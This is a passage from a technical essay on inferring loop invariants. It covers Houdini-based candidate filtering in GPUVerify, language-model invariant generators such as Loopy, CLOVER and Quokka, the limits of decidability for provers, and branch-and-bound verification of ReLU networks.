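All three hold initially, when the values are 1, 2 and 3. Each relies on another, so none can be proved until all three are on the list. Adding the two missing candidates to the original seven makes Houdini return all three inequalities along with 0 ≤ i ≤ 10000. With "j = 2i" and "j ≤ 200", only one relied on the other.

In general, the candidates must include a subset that is inductive and implies the property to be proved. If they do, Houdini keeps all of that subset, whatever else is on the list. The subset may have to contain facts that are of no interest in themselves, such as a fact about z when the programmer only wants to know that x and y differ.

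GPU kernels also have supporting facts of this kind. Suppose a loop contains a barrier, and its counter i starts at the thread's number t and increases by the group size on every pass. To rule out barrier divergence, GPUVerify has to show that all threads in the group leave the loop after the same number of passes. One rule adds the guess that i − t has the same value in both simulated threads. This is of little interest to the programmer, but it can help prove that both threads continue or stop together.

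Proving a loop's invariant may also require an invariant from another loop. When one loop follows another, the first loop's invariant may be needed to prove initiation for the second. When loops are nested, each may need the other's invariant. Of the 383 kernels, 122 had at least three loops, and one had 48.

Program analysis can sometimes make a supporting candidate unnecessary. In *Engineering a Static Verification Tool for GPU Kernels*, Bardsley, Betts and colleagues describe an analysis that finds variables whose values cannot depend on the thread's number. GPUVerify then keeps one copy of each such variable instead of two, so it doesn't need an invariant that the copies are equal. When they switched the analysis off and tested 365 kernels, 33 that had previously verified failed for lack of such invariants, and 6 more timed out.

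### Four measures of a rule

Betts and colleagues propose four measures for judging a rule that generates candidates:

- **Generality** is the number of programs in which the rule produces at least one candidate.
- **Hit rate** is the percentage of its candidates that Houdini keeps.
- **Worth** is the number of programs for which the rule is essential, meaning that the program verifies with all the rules on but fails or runs out of time when this one is off.
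- **Influence** is the effect on other rules. One rule influences another if switching it off changes the other's hit rate.

The table gives the first three for nine of the 19 rules.

| What the rule guesses | Programs with a candidate | Hit rate | Programs for which it is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop counter is at least, or at most, its initial value | 255 | 47% | 30 |
| A thread writes or reads at regular intervals | 211 | 89% | 88 |
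| The loop counter is not negative | 190 | 75% | 0 |
| The loop counter moves at regular intervals | 149 | 87% | 113 |
| A switched-off thread's recorded accesses do not change | 84 | 100% | 3 |
| The position reveals the thread | 70 | 74% | 36 |
| A variable is zero or a power of two | 55 | 40% | 16 |
| The counter minus its initial value is the same in both threads | 46 | 91% | 32 |
| One power of two grows as another shrinks | 14 | 4% | 10 |

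Most rules applied to a good variety of programs. They rarely produced candidates for the 130 trivial kernels, which do not need any, and no rule did so for more than 17 of them.

Hit rates ranged from 4% to 100%, with six rules at or near 100%. This surprised the researchers, who had meant the rules to guess freely and expected many failures. But the hit rate is a poor guide to usefulness, because a rule can score highly by generating obvious facts. The rule about switched-off threads was never wrong but was essential for only 3 programs. The rule about pairs of powers of two was wrong 96% of the time, yet 10 of the 14 programs in which it produced candidates could not be verified without it. It generates many candidates per program, and one or two good ones may be enough.

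Three rules were not essential for any program. They were useful when the researchers introduced them, but more general rules had since made them redundant. For example, the guess that a loop counter is not negative adds nothing if another rule already produces the guess that the counter never falls below its initial value of 0. The test switches off one rule at a time, so two rules that could each replace the other would also both score zero. A low score therefore does not prove that several rules can be removed together.

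Switching off a rule can lower the hit rates of the others but never raise them, because Houdini can't prove more from a shorter list. Only 43 of more than 300 pairs of rules showed any influence. The main exceptions were two rules about loop counters, which kernels often use to calculate array positions.

Most rules, then, did not depend on one another, which makes it easier to add or remove one. Many candidates may still need support, but it could come from other candidates produced by the same rule. For example, a rule that guessed that any two variables differ would produce all three inequalities for the cycling loop. Support may also have come from handwritten invariants, which the researchers left switched on during these experiments.

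### How many programs GPUVerify verified

Of the 253 programs that need invariants, GPUVerify verified none with all 19 rules off and 231 with all of them on. The failures include kernels that hit the 30-minute time limit. Five others contain real data races, so no invariant could have produced a proof for them. One of the races the researchers reported was in an NVIDIA sample, and NVIDIA fixed it in a later release.

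The figure of 231 reflects other sources of invariants as well as guessing. The result with the rules off shows that the guesses were necessary, but some programs also needed handwritten invariants. For 88 compiler-generated kernels, Betts and colleagues had worked with the compiler's lead developer to make the compiler produce invariants about memory access, which GPUVerify then checked.

The researchers also supplied preconditions for 61% of the kernels. They obtained most of these by running the application and recording the values it passed to the kernel. For the matrix example, this gave the condition that the height is 8, so the proof covers only that height. Narrower conditions can make invariants easier to guess.

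The researchers had also designed the rules by studying the same programs they tested them on. An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how such rules perform on new programs. In 2014 Betts and colleagues reported that they had tuned the first version of GPUVerify on one set of kernels and then run it on 70 others that were unfamiliar to them. It verified 49 of these without help, a success rate of 70%, which is well below the 91% on the kernels that the researchers had used to write the rules. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first version had fewer capabilities.

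### The price of more guesses

Extra candidates slow verification because they make each query larger and give Houdini more to refute. They would be harmless if the prover had unlimited time. Betts and colleagues measured the slowdown by switching on the rules in the order they had written them, with a limit of 10 minutes per program. GPUVerify took 233 minutes to process the whole collection without any rules and 346 minutes with all of them. The time for trivial kernels roughly doubled, although the guesses did not help with these. Houdini accounted for 74% of the running time.

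With the rules on, GPUVerify did not finish within 30 minutes on one program that it had verified within 10 minutes without any candidates. The likely cause is the loop-bound rule, which produced formulas that were hard for the solver to prove. The number of trivial kernels verified therefore fell from 130 to 129.

### Refuting false guesses early

Most of this work goes into checking candidates that Houdini will eventually discard, so Betts and colleagues looked for ways to discard them with less computation. They tried four analyses, each of which considers only some of the ways a candidate can fail. Houdini would also have refuted any candidate that one of these analyses refutes, so removing it early does not change the final result.

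One analysis checks only initiation, and another checks only consecution. A third follows each loop for at most one pass. The fourth runs the kernel on concrete inputs, up to five times, and stops each run after 1,000 loop iterations in total.

Of the seven original candidates for the cycling loop, checking initiation refutes "i ≠ 0" and "i > 0". Running the program also refutes "i = 0" after one pass, but the run stops long before i reaches 10000, so it leaves "i < 10000" for Houdini. Checking only consecution refutes nothing, because the prover keeps assuming both i = 0 and i ≠ 0.

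On a Windows machine, running the kernels refuted 2.9 candidates per second and checking initiation refuted 0.73, compared with 0.32 for Houdini. Checking consecution alone was slower than Houdini. The first two analyses also complemented each other, since both refuted only 12% of the candidates that at least one of them refuted.

A high refutation rate is useful only if the remaining candidates are not the ones that take most of the time. The researchers therefore measured the time taken to reach the final invariant, first with one analysis running before Houdini, and then with the two fastest analyses running alongside it. They used two machines with the same processor and memory but different operating systems.

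| Arrangement | Machine | Overall speedup | Best case for one program | Worst case for one program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis, then Houdini | Windows | 1.17× | 93.58× faster | 10.24× slower |
| One analysis, then Houdini | Linux | 1.01× | 48.34× faster | 43.31× slower |
| Two analyses alongside Houdini | Windows | 1.27× | 91.18× faster | 3.15× slower |
| Two analyses alongside Houdini | Linux | 1.11× | 44.60× faster | 3.17× slower |

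The first two rows combine results from different analyses. On Windows, for instance, running the kernels first gave both the best overall speedup and the best single case, while the worst case came from checking consecution first. The best-case speedup is a lower bound because Houdini alone reached its 600-second limit before finishing, whereas with test runs it finished in 6.41 seconds.

In the worst case on Linux, running the analysis first raised GPUVerify's time on a kernel from 7.49 to 324.33 seconds. On Windows, the time for the same kernel rose from 11.31 to 27.04 seconds. The analysis executed the same number of statements on both machines, and the researchers attribute the difference to the software that ran their interpreter.

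Running the analyses alongside Houdini largely solves this problem, because Houdini does not have to wait for slow analyses. Some programs still took about three times as long, because the order in which candidates are removed changes the queries sent to the solver, and some queries take much longer to answer.

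## Loopy: language models as the source of guesses

Betts and colleagues had to notice a pattern in GPU programs before they could write a rule for it. A language model has learned from a great deal of code, so it can propose formulas without such a rule, even for a program that nobody has studied. *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models* presents Loopy, a tool that Microsoft researchers built in 2023. Loopy gives a model a C program and treats its answers as candidate invariants that must still be proved. The model is itself a neural network, but Loopy proves properties only of the C program.

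### From prompt to proof

Loopy's prompt contains the program, a short explanation of loop invariants and some general hints, such as to bound every variable and to use implications where the code branches. It also tells the model to split conjunctions into their parts, so that Houdini can discard one part and keep another. Loopy then works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a set of invariants, insert them into the program and run Frama-C, a verifier for C that checks the invariants it receives but does not look for others. If Frama-C proves the program's assertions, stop.
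2. Otherwise ask again, up to a fixed number of times. The model picks its words partly at random, so each answer is a new sample.
3. If no single answer works, pool all the guesses and run Houdini on them.
4. If that fails too, send the guesses back to the model with Frama-C's error messages and ask for a corrected set. Check the new set, run Houdini on it if necessary, and repeat up to a fixed number of times.

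Models sometimes write formulas that break the rules of Frama-C's language. Frama-C then reports where the error is and cannot check the other formulas. Loopy's version of Houdini deletes the faulty formula and runs Frama-C again, repeating this until Frama-C can read all the remaining formulas. Only then does it start removing refuted ones. In step 4, the model receives the error message and can correct the formula instead.

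The advice in the repair prompt depends on how a guess failed. If a guess fails only initiation, the model should add a clause that covers the state before the loop. If it fails only consecution, the model should strengthen the guess. If Frama-C can prove a guess only by assuming others that have failed, the model should repair those others first.

### Why two failed answers can make a proof

The Loopy researchers give this loop as an example, where n is a whole number and at least 0:

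```
x := n
y := 0
while x > 0:
    x := x - 1
    y := y + 1
```

The aim is to prove that y = n when the loop ends. Suppose the model's first answer is "x + y = n" and "y < n", and its second is "x ≥ 0" and "y ≤ n".

The first answer fails. "y < n" is false at the start if n is 0, so Houdini removes it. "x + y = n" is inductive, but at the end of the loop we know only that x ≤ 0, so the state x = −1, y = n + 1 is still possible.

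The second answer also fails. "y ≤ n" is true, but the answer does not exclude the unreachable state x = 5, y = n, from which one pass through the loop makes y equal to n + 1. Houdini therefore discards "y ≤ n" and keeps only "x ≥ 0", which does not mention y.

If we pool the four guesses, Houdini removes "y < n" and keeps the other three. It can keep "y ≤ n" because the loop body runs only when x > 0, so "x + y = n" gives y < n before a pass and therefore y ≤ n after it. When the loop ends, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 give x = 0, so y = n. Houdini would have removed "y ≤ n" from the second answer alone, because that answer lacked "x + y = n", which the first answer supplied.

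Houdini discarded the wrong guess because, with a sound checker, it returns only invariants, however bad the model's guesses are. Bad guesses can still waste time and leave programs unproved.

### Formulas that no rule anticipated

Houdini can use an "or" only inside a candidate. Someone who writes rules for generating candidates must therefore foresee each useful "or", as Betts and colleagues did for powers of two, while a language model can write one to suit the program it is given.

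In one of Loopy's test programs, x starts at 1 and y has no initial value. Each pass sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x, until x exceeds 10, and the program asserts that y < 10 at the end. The model's first guesses included "y < 10", which can fail before the first pass because y could then be anything. On the fourth repair attempt it produced the candidate

x = 1 ∨ y = 10 − x + 1.

The left half covers the state before the loop and the right half covers every later state. At the end x is at least 11, so the right half must hold, and y is at most 0.

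Models can also suggest candidates that help prove other candidates. Another program adds a positive number to i and 1 to k on each pass, stops once i reaches 1,000,000, and asserts that k ≤ 1,000,000. Like "j ≤ 200" in the earlier example, this assertion is not inductive by itself, but it can be proved together with "k ≤ i". Loopy found both. Ultimate Automizer (UAutomizer), a leading verifier that searches for invariants without a language model, failed to verify this program.

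### Loopy's results in 2023

The researchers tested Loopy on 469 C programs from earlier studies and from SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers. Each program has a single loop, a single function and no arrays or pointers, and its assertions are true. With GPT-4 and 15 samples per program, at least one answer was enough by itself to prove the assertions in 293 programs. Pooling the samples and running Houdini raised this to 383. Using 8 samples and up to 7 repairs, for the same maximum of 15 answers, raised it to 398.

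With Houdini, Loopy solved 383 programs when the prompt included the hints and the explanation, and 327 when it included neither. The choice of model mattered less once Houdini filtered the guesses, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo then solved 370.

UAutomizer solved 430 of the same programs, more than Loopy. But Loopy solved 31 that UAutomizer did not, so together they solved 461. Of the 71 programs that Loopy failed to solve, 44 needed disjunctions, either because the loop changes its behaviour partway through or because it may not run at all. For another 10, the model found a correct set of invariants but Frama-C failed to prove it.

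### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Several later tools give the model a smaller task. In Clause2Inv, a 2025 system that *BALI* (2026) describes, the model writes only simple comparisons such as "a > 1". A separate program joins them with "and" and "or", and an SMT solver checks the result. Because the number of possible combinations grows quickly, *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds the invariant one lemma at a time. Each lemma must hold initially, and if it and the earlier lemmas hold before a step, it must still hold afterwards. Every accepted lemma rules out some states, which makes the next one easier to prove. Statements whose proofs depend on one another, like the three inequalities for the loop that cycles 1, 2 and 3, must be added together as one lemma. If the model's comparisons do not yield a new lemma, *LimICE* looks for one with an older machine-learning method that builds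 decision trees.

LimICE solved 349 of 367 programs with linear arithmetic. The model it uses, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 195 when it had to write complete invariants on its own. Combining the pieces accounted for most of the difference, and by itself raised the total to 322.

*Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the disjunctions that caused most of Loopy's failures. Its tool, CLOVER, asks the model for a separate formula for each branch of the loop and joins the formulas with "or". If the solver rejects the result, it returns a state that breaks the invariant, which CLOVER uses to identify which branch's formula to replace.

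One of their programs adds 1 to x on each pass, while y changes by 1, 4, −4 and −1 per pass in four successive phases. The model's first attempt got the phase boundaries right but the arithmetic wrong in three phases. For the third phase it gave y = −3x + 25000, which CLOVER eventually corrected to y = −4x + 28000. CLOVER could not solve this program without the ability to repair one branch at a time.

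In programs with several loops, the proof of one loop can need an invariant of another, a problem that GPUVerify also met. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a version of bubble sort whose inner loop moves one element down into place. The outer loop's invariant is that the first part of the array is sorted. To show that this still holds after the inner loop, the inner loop's invariants must also state that the elements from the moving one upwards are in order, and that every element below it is no larger than any element above it. A tool that looks at the inner loop alone is unlikely to guess either fact. InvWeaver reasons backwards from the failed proof to find what the inner loop must guarantee, and gives that condition to the language model as a target. It also discards a guess only after it has failed in several contexts, whereas Houdini discards it after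 the first failure.

In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that better models had made Loopy's pooling, filtering and repair unnecessary. Quokka takes one guess from the model, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the guess is an invariant and whether the assertion holds if we assume it. To prove that x is not 700, for example, the model may guess that x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. A single guess can prove more here than in Loopy, because UAutomizer can find supporting invariants and Loopy's verifier, Frama-C, cannot. With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 710 of 866 SV-COMP programs within 500 seconds each. Extra samples still helped, up to about eight, but Quokka uses the one that gives the fastest proof instead of combining them.

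Smaller models can guess invariants after suitable training. In *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026) trained models on shortened invariants from UAutomizer. They reduced one formula with 21 alternatives to 5x + 3y = 300. A model with 14 billion parameters trained this way matched GPT-5.2 on total verification time.

Results on repair are mixed. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, found that the best prompts produced a correct invariant for up to 78% of their problems, but that models repaired at most 16% of failed ones, even when given the variable values that caused the failure. They tested GPT-4o and Mistral-large, which are now old. More specific feedback seems to work better. Of 54 programs with several phases, CLOVER solved 35 when it repaired one branch at a time and 27 when the model had to rewrite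 the whole invariant. LORIS, the tool in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), uses a solver to check the steps of the model's reasoning and returns those that fail. In CLOVER's tests it did well on nonlinear arithmetic but solved only 18 of those 54 programs. Wang and colleagues attribute the low score to feedback on single steps, which does not reveal a fault in the structure of the whole formula, such as a missing "or".

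The table compares three of the 2026 tools with the strongest other tool in the same experiment. LaM4Inv filters and reassembles parts of a model's answers, and PAL2Inv prompts the model for guesses about all the branches at once.

| Tool | Test programs | Solved | Best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimICE (Fan and colleagues) | 367 with linear arithmetic | 349 | 311 (Clause2Inv) |
| LimICE | 50 with nonlinear arithmetic | 47 | 38 (Clause2Inv) |
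| CLOVER (Wang and colleagues) | 316 with linear arithmetic | 311 | 311 (LaM4Inv) |
| CLOVER | 50 with nonlinear arithmetic | 44 | 43 (LORIS) |
| CLOVER | 54 with several phases | 35 | 29 (PAL2Inv) |
| InvWeaver (Wu and colleagues) | 82 with several loops | 72 | 40 |

These figures do not rank LimICE against CLOVER. Neither team tested the other's tool, and CLOVER used a different model, GPT-5.1.

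### Comparison with verifiers that use no language model

The case for language models is weaker when they are compared with a good symbolic verifier. Wei and colleagues reran Loopy on its own 469 programs with a ten-minute limit per program. Loopy solved 403 and UAutomizer solved 413. In the first ten seconds, UAutomizer solved 372 and Loopy solved none. Quokka mainly saves time. UAutomizer could not finish 21 of the 710 programs Quokka solved when both had 60 seconds, but there was only one it could not finish when both had 500 seconds. Pinto and colleagues accept that verifiers built on language models do not yet have a significant advantage over UAutomizer.

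Tools that use language models do better than UAutomizer on some hard programs. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Quokka solved 24 of 47 programs that an earlier team had selected because UAutomizer could not solve them in ten minutes. On the 54 multiphase programs, CLOVER solved 35 and UAutomizer solved 19. The CLOVER comparison may be unfair to UAutomizer, because Wang and colleagues counted a success only if they could extract an invariant from UAutomizer's output that passed their own check. On present evidence, it makes sense to run both kinds of tool.

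### Training data, short loops and solver time

Many of the test programs have been public for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Wei and colleagues argue that this exposure does not directly reveal the answers, because SV-COMP publishes the programs without the invariants. However, the Loopy researchers noticed that some comments in their programs described the loop or the invariant it needed. They removed all comments, but a model could have read the originals in training. Memorised answers would make the success rates a poor guide to unfamiliar programs, though the proofs would still be correct because the checker treats every guess alike.

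The programs are also short, averaging 25 lines in Loopy's collection, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are generally simpler than real software. Programs in Quokka's collection average 52 lines and often have several loops, arrays or pointers, while InvWeaver's include sorting, searching and graph algorithms from a standard textbook. These are harder tests, but still far from a large application. Success rates can also fall quickly on harder programs. LimICE solved 312 of 313 programs from older collections, but 37 of 54 that its developers adapted from another competition.

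Solver time may be the harder limit to overcome. Among the cases where GPT-5.2's guess did not help, Wei and colleagues found that UAutomizer refuted the guess in 56 but ran out of time on at least one of its two questions in 490. Weak guesses were often partly responsible. In a sample of 50 timeouts from three leading models, 19 guesses merely repeated the assertion and 9 were trivial bounds. In other cases the solver was the obstacle. One program starts two variables, c and y, at 0 and adds 1 to both on every pass. The model guessed "c = y", which takes one line to prove by hand, but the loop also contains an assertion with sixth powers of y, and UAutomizer did not confirm the guess in time.

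## What provers can decide, and what is lost when they cannot

Houdini removes every candidate that the prover fails to prove. The candidate may be false, its proof may need another invariant that is not on the list, or the prover may have run out of time, as UAutomizer did on "c = y". A better prover would avoid the timeouts for some kinds of formula, but for others no prover can decide every formula. For neural networks, a prover that always reaches an answer may take far too long.

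A prover is sound if it never accepts a false statement, and complete if it accepts every true statement in its class. A decision procedure answers every question in a class correctly after finitely many steps.

### Which formulas have decision procedures

| Kind of formula | Example | Decision procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic, over whole or real numbers | if j = 2i and i ≤ 99, then j ≤ 198 | Yes |
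| Polynomials over the real numbers | a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0 | Yes |
| Polynomials over the whole numbers | n² ≥ n | No |
| "For all" statements about arrays or arbitrary functions, combined with arithmetic | every number from 0 to N − 1 occurs in A | No, in general |
| Real arithmetic with the exponential function | eˣ ≥ 1 + x | Unknown |
| Real arithmetic with the exponential function, sine, π and log 2 | sin(πx) = 0 | No |

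Linear arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, which is enough to express "j = 2i" and "j ≤ 200". When a program multiplies two variables, whether a prover can decide the resulting formulas depends on the kind of number. They are decidable over the real numbers, though often slow to decide. They are undecidable over the whole numbers, because a decision procedure would also determine whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

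*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) summarises what is known about deciding formulas over the real numbers. In the 1950s, the logician Alfred Tarski asked whether the problem is still decidable when formulas can include the exponential function, and the question remains open. Adding sine and π makes the problem undecidable. Since sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number (see the last example in the table), formulas with sine can express the undecidable questions about whole numbers.

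The integers in a real program have a fixed size, so a prover could in principle try every value. But two 64-bit variables have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations of values, so this is rarely practical.

### How one unproved candidate takes others with it

The following loop adds up squared differences between pairs of whole numbers:

```
d := 0
total := 0
while there is more input:
    total := total + d
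    read a and b
    d := a*a - 2*a*b + b*b
```

The candidates "d ≥ 0" and "total ≥ 0" are both true because the last line sets d to (a − b)². A good solver can prove that (a − b)² ≥ 0, but we assume here that the prover stops at the multiplication and returns "unknown".

In round 1, Houdini removes "d ≥ 0" because the prover returned "unknown". It keeps "total ≥ 0" because the prover may still assume d ≥ 0 when it checks the addition. In round 2 that assumption is gone. The state total = 0, d = −1 satisfies the one remaining candidate, but after a pass total is −1, so Houdini removes "total ≥ 0" too. The round 2 check involved only addition and the prover returned the correct result, but Houdini still lost both invariants because of the one "unknown" in round 1.

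Houdini is guaranteed to keep the largest provable set only if extra assumptions never stop the prover from finding a proof. Time limits can break this condition. Suppose A is a true candidate that the prover can prove without other candidates, and B is a false one that makes the query so complicated that the prover times out. In round 1, Houdini drops B because it is false and A because of the timeout. It never tries A again, so it returns nothing. Similarly, GPUVerify verified one program without any candidates but ran out of time with them.

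The prover could instead treat the loop's variables as real numbers, because real polynomials have a decision procedure. It could then prove that a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0 for all real numbers. This substitution is sound because whatever holds for all real numbers also holds for whole numbers. It is incomplete because some statements hold for whole numbers but not for all real numbers. For example, n² ≥ n is true of every whole number, but the real-number prover rejects it and returns n = 0.5 as a counterexample.

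### Learning from failed proofs

Many provers replace an undecidable question with a decidable question about a stronger statement. For example, an SMT solver may apply a "for all" statement to a finite number of terms and ignore the rest. A prover may also expand the recursive definition of a linked list a fixed number of times. If the stronger statement is true, so is the original. If it is false, the solver returns values that violate it, but these values, like n = 0.5, may not describe any state of the program.

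This causes trouble for tools that learn invariants from counterexamples, because they expect real program states. Daniel Neider and his colleagues addressed the problem in *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines*. Their method ignores the values themselves and uses only the truth of each predicate, before and after the code that the prover was checking. The learner proposes an invariant built from a fixed list of predicates with "and" and "or". If the proof fails, the prover returns one of three kinds of feedback:

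- **The invariant could not be established initially.** Suppose the solver's values make p and q false. The prover then failed to show even "p or q", so no later guess may imply "p or q". If the guess is a conjunction, the learner has to drop both.
- **The invariant was too weak to prove the final assertion.** Suppose p and r were true in the solver's values. Assuming both was not enough, so a later guess has to contain something that does not follow from them.
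- **A step might not preserve the invariant.** Suppose p and r were true before the step and q was false after it. A later guess must either assume something that does not follow from p and r, or avoid implying q.

Each answer excludes many guesses at once. This is safe only if the prover is "normal", meaning that if it can prove a result from some assumptions, it can also prove it from stronger ones, and if it can prove a conclusion, it can also prove any weaker one. Without the second condition, the prover might fail on "p or q" but succeed on "p and r", and the feedback would then exclude a guess that works. "Stronger" and "weaker" refer only to how a formula combines its predicates, so a normal prover does not have to be able to derive x > 3 from x > 5.

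Neider and colleagues prove that, for a normal prover and a finite list of predicates, the method finds a combination of the predicates that allows the prover to verify the program, if one exists. After each failure, the feedback excludes the combination just tried but never one that the prover could use, and there are finitely many to try. The theorem does not cover a solver that stops after a time limit, because it returns no values to learn from.

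One of their examples shows that the wording of a candidate invariant can matter a lot. An array A contains each number from 0 to N − 1 exactly once, and a loop builds its inverse B by setting B[A[i]] to i for every i. If A is 2, 0, 1, then B is 1, 2, 0. The programmer wants to prove that no value occurs twice in B. This follows if A[B[x]] = x for every x in range, because if B[x] and B[y] were equal, then x and y would be too.

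The list of predicates contains this statement twice. The second version adds the condition inImage(x), where inImage is a function that always returns true, so the two versions mean the same thing. The prover can prove only the second, because the proof uses the fact that every x occurs somewhere in A, and the solver applies this fact only to numbers for which the term inImage(x) appears in the query. After one failed attempt, the feedback leads the learner to drop the first version and keep the second, and the proof succeeds.

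The researchers tested the method on 82 routines that process lists and trees, including searches, insertions and deletions. Many came from the GNU C library. They removed the handwritten loop invariants and some of the contracts, generated predicates from templates and used Houdini as the learner. The method found what the prover needed for all 82 routines. The median time was under 10 seconds for most of the collections the routines came from, but copying a sorted list took 28 minutes. A routine that inserts an element before a given one had the most predicates, 795, of which Houdini kept 114 after 279 rounds.

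The method also verified 12 programs whose specifications contain "for all" statements about arrays or recursively defined functions, each in under a minute. These programs had between 109 and 1,264 predicates. The array-inverting program took 126 rounds and 9 seconds.

These results show that an incomplete prover need not be a serious obstacle if the list contains predicates the prover can use. They do not show how often a list will contain such predicates. The templates already described sorted lists, search trees and the other structures in the test programs, and for the 12 array programs the researchers built templates from the specifications. The researchers did not compare their tool with another, because they knew of none that could verify all the list and tree routines.

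### Why ReLU networks are hard in the worst case

Queries about a single pass through a ReLU network are decidable when the conditions on the input and output are linear. A ReLU neuron is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. Once the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on and which are off, is fixed, every layer is linear and so is the whole network. The query then becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. A network with n ReLU neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so a verifier can check them all and is certain to finish.

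But 2ⁿ grows very fast. ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, uses networks with 300 neurons each, so each network has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns.

Isac and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

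The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. A clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", for example "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. This clause fails only if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, so the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

returns 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Use one such neuron per clause, and let the first output y₁ be 1 minus their sum. Then y₁ ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds.

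A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the query has to exclude those. For x between 0 and 1, the expression

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0, so it is zero only at the two ends. Let the second output y₂ be the sum of these expressions over all variables. Now the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast.

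The annual competition for network verifiers tests its entrants on networks of this kind because the organisers can generate problems with known answers. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 four tools solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables each. These results show that worst-case hardness does not make every problem hard in practice.

For invariants, the useful answer is that no counterexample exists, but this is harder to confirm than a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. No short certificate is known that would always confirm the absence of counterexamples, so users mostly have to trust the verifier. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

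### Splitting cases and propagating bounds

Verifiers skip most of the 2ⁿ patterns because many neurons are stable, meaning they stay on or stay off for every input in the region of interest. Only unstable neurons need two cases. In the small network from the first section, all four hidden neurons are stable under the precondition x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so a verifier needs to check only one of the 16 patterns.

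To find stable neurons, a verifier propagates bounds. It starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer. This takes little time even for a large network, and the ranges are sound because they always contain the true values. They are often too wide, however. Consider a network that computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The output y is the difference between two neurons whose values are equal, so it is always 0. Interval analysis gives each neuron the range 0 to 1 but does not record that their values are equal, so it concludes only that y lies between −1 and 1. The candidate "y ≤ 0" is true, but a verifier that relies on these bounds cannot prove it, so Houdini would remove it.

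Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If x ≤ 0, both neurons return 0, and if x > 0, both return x, so y = 0 in either case.

Better bounds help, but not enough to avoid splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This gives

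y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

The verifier adjusts α to make the bound as tight as possible. The best choice here is α = ½, which cancels the x terms and leaves y ≤ ½. This is tighter than y ≤ 1 but does not prove y ≤ 0. If the verifier then splits the range at x = 0, the lines become exact on each side, and the verifier gets y = 0.

Splitting the range helps less with plain intervals. On the right half, each neuron still ranges from 0 to 1, so the bound on y is still 1. Cutting that half into 100 pieces reduces the bound to 0.01, and more pieces reduce it further, but no finite number of pieces proves "y ≤ 0".

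The remaining error matters if the network is part of a loop. Suppose each step adds y to a variable s that starts at 0. If y ≤ 0 is proved, the invariant s ≤ 0 follows immediately. With only y ≤ 0.01, s might grow by 0.01 at every step, so no fixed upper bound on s is inductive.

Most leading verifiers combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate bounds and stop if these settle the question. Otherwise, they split the inputs or an unstable neuron into cases and calculate new bounds for each. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that the number of cases can still grow exponentially, and that some of these tools are complete only if they continue splitting until no cases remain.

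The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and then calculated bounds with straight lines, but never split. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison is inexact because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The difference also varied greatly between problems. SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN 121 on a set of networks that classify malware, but the figures were 54 and 139 on ACAS Xu.

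As with the array example, how hard a function is to verify depends on how it is written as well as on what it computes. One of the competition's collections uses a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable. The new network computes the same function but is harder to verify. α,β-CROWN still solved all 120 problems in that collection, while SuperSimple solved 52.

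A verifier that only propagates intervals is normal in the sense above, because an extra assumption can only narrow the input ranges, and narrower input ranges never produce wider output ranges. A verifier that uses branch and bound with a time limit may not be normal, because changing the query may change the order of the splits and so how long they take.

### Smooth activation functions and transformers

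ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a finite number of linear cases covers the whole network. Activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), and the similarly defined tanh are curved, so no finite set of linear cases describes them exactly.

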